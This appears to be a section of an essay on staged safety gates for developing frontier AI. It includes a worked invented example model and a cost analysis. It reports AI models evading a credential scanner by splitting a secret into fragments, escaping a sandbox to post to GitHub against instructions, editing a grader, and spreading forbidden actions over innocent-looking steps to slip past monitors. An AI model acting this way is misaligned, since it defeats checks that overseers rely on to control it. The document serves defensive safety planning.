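If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail for unrelated reasons, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the same trick defeats all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. AstraZeneca's seven back-up molecules added just as little protection because they all failed for the same toxicity.

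An incident at OpenAI shows how safeguards can share a flaw. OpenAI reports that after a scanner blocked a long-running model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later. A second scanner that looked for the same unbroken string would have missed the fragments too. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, which can catch a plan whose separate steps look harmless. Using a different base model for the monitor would be a further precaution, since a copy of the model under review may share its blind spots.

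### When to reopen a decision

A go decision covers a model with particular tools, users and safeguards, and all of these change. Buhl and colleagues therefore build a buffer into their sample safety case. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Once the model goes beyond this buffer, the developer needs a new case.

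OpenAI already has a milder rule for the safety reports it prepares under EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the reports at least every six months and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk.

A lab could combine these ideas, though this combination is an inference. It would reopen a decision after a serious incident, after somebody breaks an important safeguard, when the model exceeds the buffer, or after six months if none of these happens. Until it decided again, it would return to the last arrangement that had passed a gate. For example, it might restrict a publicly available model to vetted partners again, or use an older model for the risky tasks. Anthropic's policy once contained a strict version of this fallback. If the company could not adequately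 protect a model, it would replace that model with a less capable one and, in the worst case, delete the original model's weights.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence with the long-running model. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI withdrew internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and replayed some of the earlier tasks with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

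The lab may also have to undo what the model did while it was approved. Labs use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a fault in one model can spread to its successor. OpenAI's guidelines would make every such use easy to trace, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家. Retesting and a reopening rule both offer little protection once the lab has published the weights.

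### One invented model at all six gates

The model Heron and all the numbers in this example are invented. Heron's lab plans to spend $20 million on small runs, $280 million on pretraining and $200 million on RL. Without gates, it would release Heron to the public after 40 weeks.

At **Gate 1**, the lab decides to go ahead with Heron. It forecasts that the model will solve 35% to 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The lab's rules require stronger monitoring and filters for any model that reaches 40%. Heron may well reach that threshold, so the lab budgets for both before it buys any computing time.

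**At Gate 2, seven methods go forward and five stop.** Researchers test 12 new training methods and task environments on small models, at $1.5 million each. The lab has decided to drop any method whose model cheats on more than 1% of its tasks. Five methods exceed that limit, after the lab has spent $7.5 million on them. One of the five had produced the best coding scores because the model had learned to edit its grader. The lab picks one of the other four at random and keeps studying it in isolation, to learn whether the gate stops good ideas.

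**Gate 3 (rework, then go).** The monitors must catch at least 96 of 100 planted escape attempts, which would give the lab 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such attempts. In the first test, they catch 83. Most of the attempts they miss spread a forbidden action over several innocent-looking steps. Engineers spend three weeks adding a monitor that reviews whole sequences, and the testers write 100 new attempts. This time the monitors catch 97. If the true catch rate had been only 90% in both tests, the chance of passing at least one would still have been just under 5%.

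**Gate 4: go with limits.** The lab runs 300 scenarios that resemble ordinary office work, and Heron takes no serious unauthorised action in any of them. But in 120 of them, its output states that the scenario may be a test. The remaining 180 are only enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1.7%, which is higher than the 1% limit the lab had set.

Following a rule it had written in advance for this case, the lab gives Heron to 200 staff for four weeks. Heron has no access to the monitoring system or to the training data for the next model. The monitors find no serious incidents in 6,000 work sessions. If they would catch 90% of such incidents, and the sessions are independent, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,800. The lab then opens Heron to the rest of its staff but keeps both restrictions.

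**Heron passes Gate 5.** It solves 46% of the hacking tasks, which is within the forecast but above the 40% threshold, so the lab can release it only if the filters work. Testers try 500 times to get past the filters and succeed three times. The lab's rule allows up to four successes, so it releases Heron to 40 vetted partners for four weeks.

**Gate 6: go.** During those weeks, outside testers make 1,500 new attempts. The lab allows at most two successes, which would give it 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 0.5%. The testers succeed once, and the lab fixes that weakness. It then releases Heron to the public with the filters in place.

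Ten weeks later, a customer connects Heron to a new debugging tool. Heron solves 61% of the hacking tasks with the tool, but the safety case covers scores only up to 55%. The lab reopens the decision and, without other customers noticing, blocks the tool for nine days while it extends the filters.

| Gate | Outcome | Cost of tests | Delay to general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go | $1m | None |
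| 2 | Go for seven methods, stop for five | $3m | 1 week |
| 3 | Rework, then go | $6m | 4 weeks |
| 4 | Go with limits | $3m | 1 week |
| 5 | Go | $4m | 1 week |
| 6 | Go | $8m | 4 weeks |
| Total | | $25m | 11 weeks |

The table leaves out the four weeks of restricted internal use, because the lab needed that time to build its filters anyway. It also leaves out monitoring. If $120 million of the RL budget is spent running Heron with tools, and monitoring adds 20% to that, as OpenAI estimated for its own workloads, monitoring costs another $24 million. Tests and monitoring together would then cost $49 million, or about 10% of the original budget.

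The delay costs much more than the tests and monitoring. If Heron would earn $40 million a week more than the model it replaces, 11 weeks cost the lab $440 million, about nine times as much. So the lab should be willing to pay for more testers if they can finish sooner. It could also have tested the monitors during pretraining, using attacks generated by an older model. The rework would then have added no delay, and the total would have fallen from 11 weeks to seven. Campos and colleagues make the same argument for doing the preparatory work early.

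Gate 3 may pay for itself even if the lab ignores harm to outsiders. The test costs $6 million to run and delays sales by a week, which brings the total to $46 million. If the lab had skipped it and discovered the weak monitors halfway through a ten-week RL run, it would still have needed three weeks to fix them. It might also have had to repeat five weeks of training, because it could no longer trust what the model had learned. The repeat would cost $100 million in computing and $200 million in delayed sales. On these numbers, the test is worthwhile if the chance of having to repeat the training is above about 15%.

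### Paperwork, softer criteria and gaps between gates

Six gates could produce a lot of paperwork and change very few decisions. Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases add documentation work and suggest templates to reduce it, but templates also make it easier to fill in a form without thinking. A lab could test its reviewers the same way it tests its monitors, by planting errors in a practice safety case and counting how many they find. It should also record what each gate changed. If 20 cases in a row pass a gate without a new limit or repair, the lab should make the gate harder to pass or remove it.

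Labs have also softened or improvised criteria under pressure. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it applied, and OpenAI was still revising its framework while its largest run was on hold. The paired criteria of Campos and colleagues offer some protection against this, because any two of the tolerable risk, the ability threshold and the required safeguard determine the third. If Heron's lab wants to raise its hacking threshold from 40% to 50% without changing its tolerable risk, it must strengthen the safeguards or explain why its earlier analysis was wrong.

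The lab could also lodge its criteria with an outside auditor before each gate. It would apply stricter criteria at once, but looser ones only from the next model. This rule would sometimes hold up a model over a test that everyone agrees is bad, so the board would need the power to grant an exception and publish its reasons. Leaders who were determined to ignore their own rules could still do so, but it would be harder to do it quietly.

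A more technical problem is that a model could change in important ways between gates. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that an important change could happen over a threefold increase or less. Heron's pretraining costs nearly 190 times as much as one of the small runs, so three fivefold increases fit between gates 2 and 3.

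The lab can reduce this risk by running automated checks each time the compute doubles, or about eight times over that range. The early checks can be simple. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts with low-cost tests and adds fuller measures once a model crosses a general capability threshold. If a check on Heron came out well above the forecast, the lab would pause pretraining and return to gate 1's question of whether it can protect the model it now expects. A half-trained model may look weaker than it is because it has not yet had RL, so before the later checks the lab should give a copy a short course of RL in isolation.
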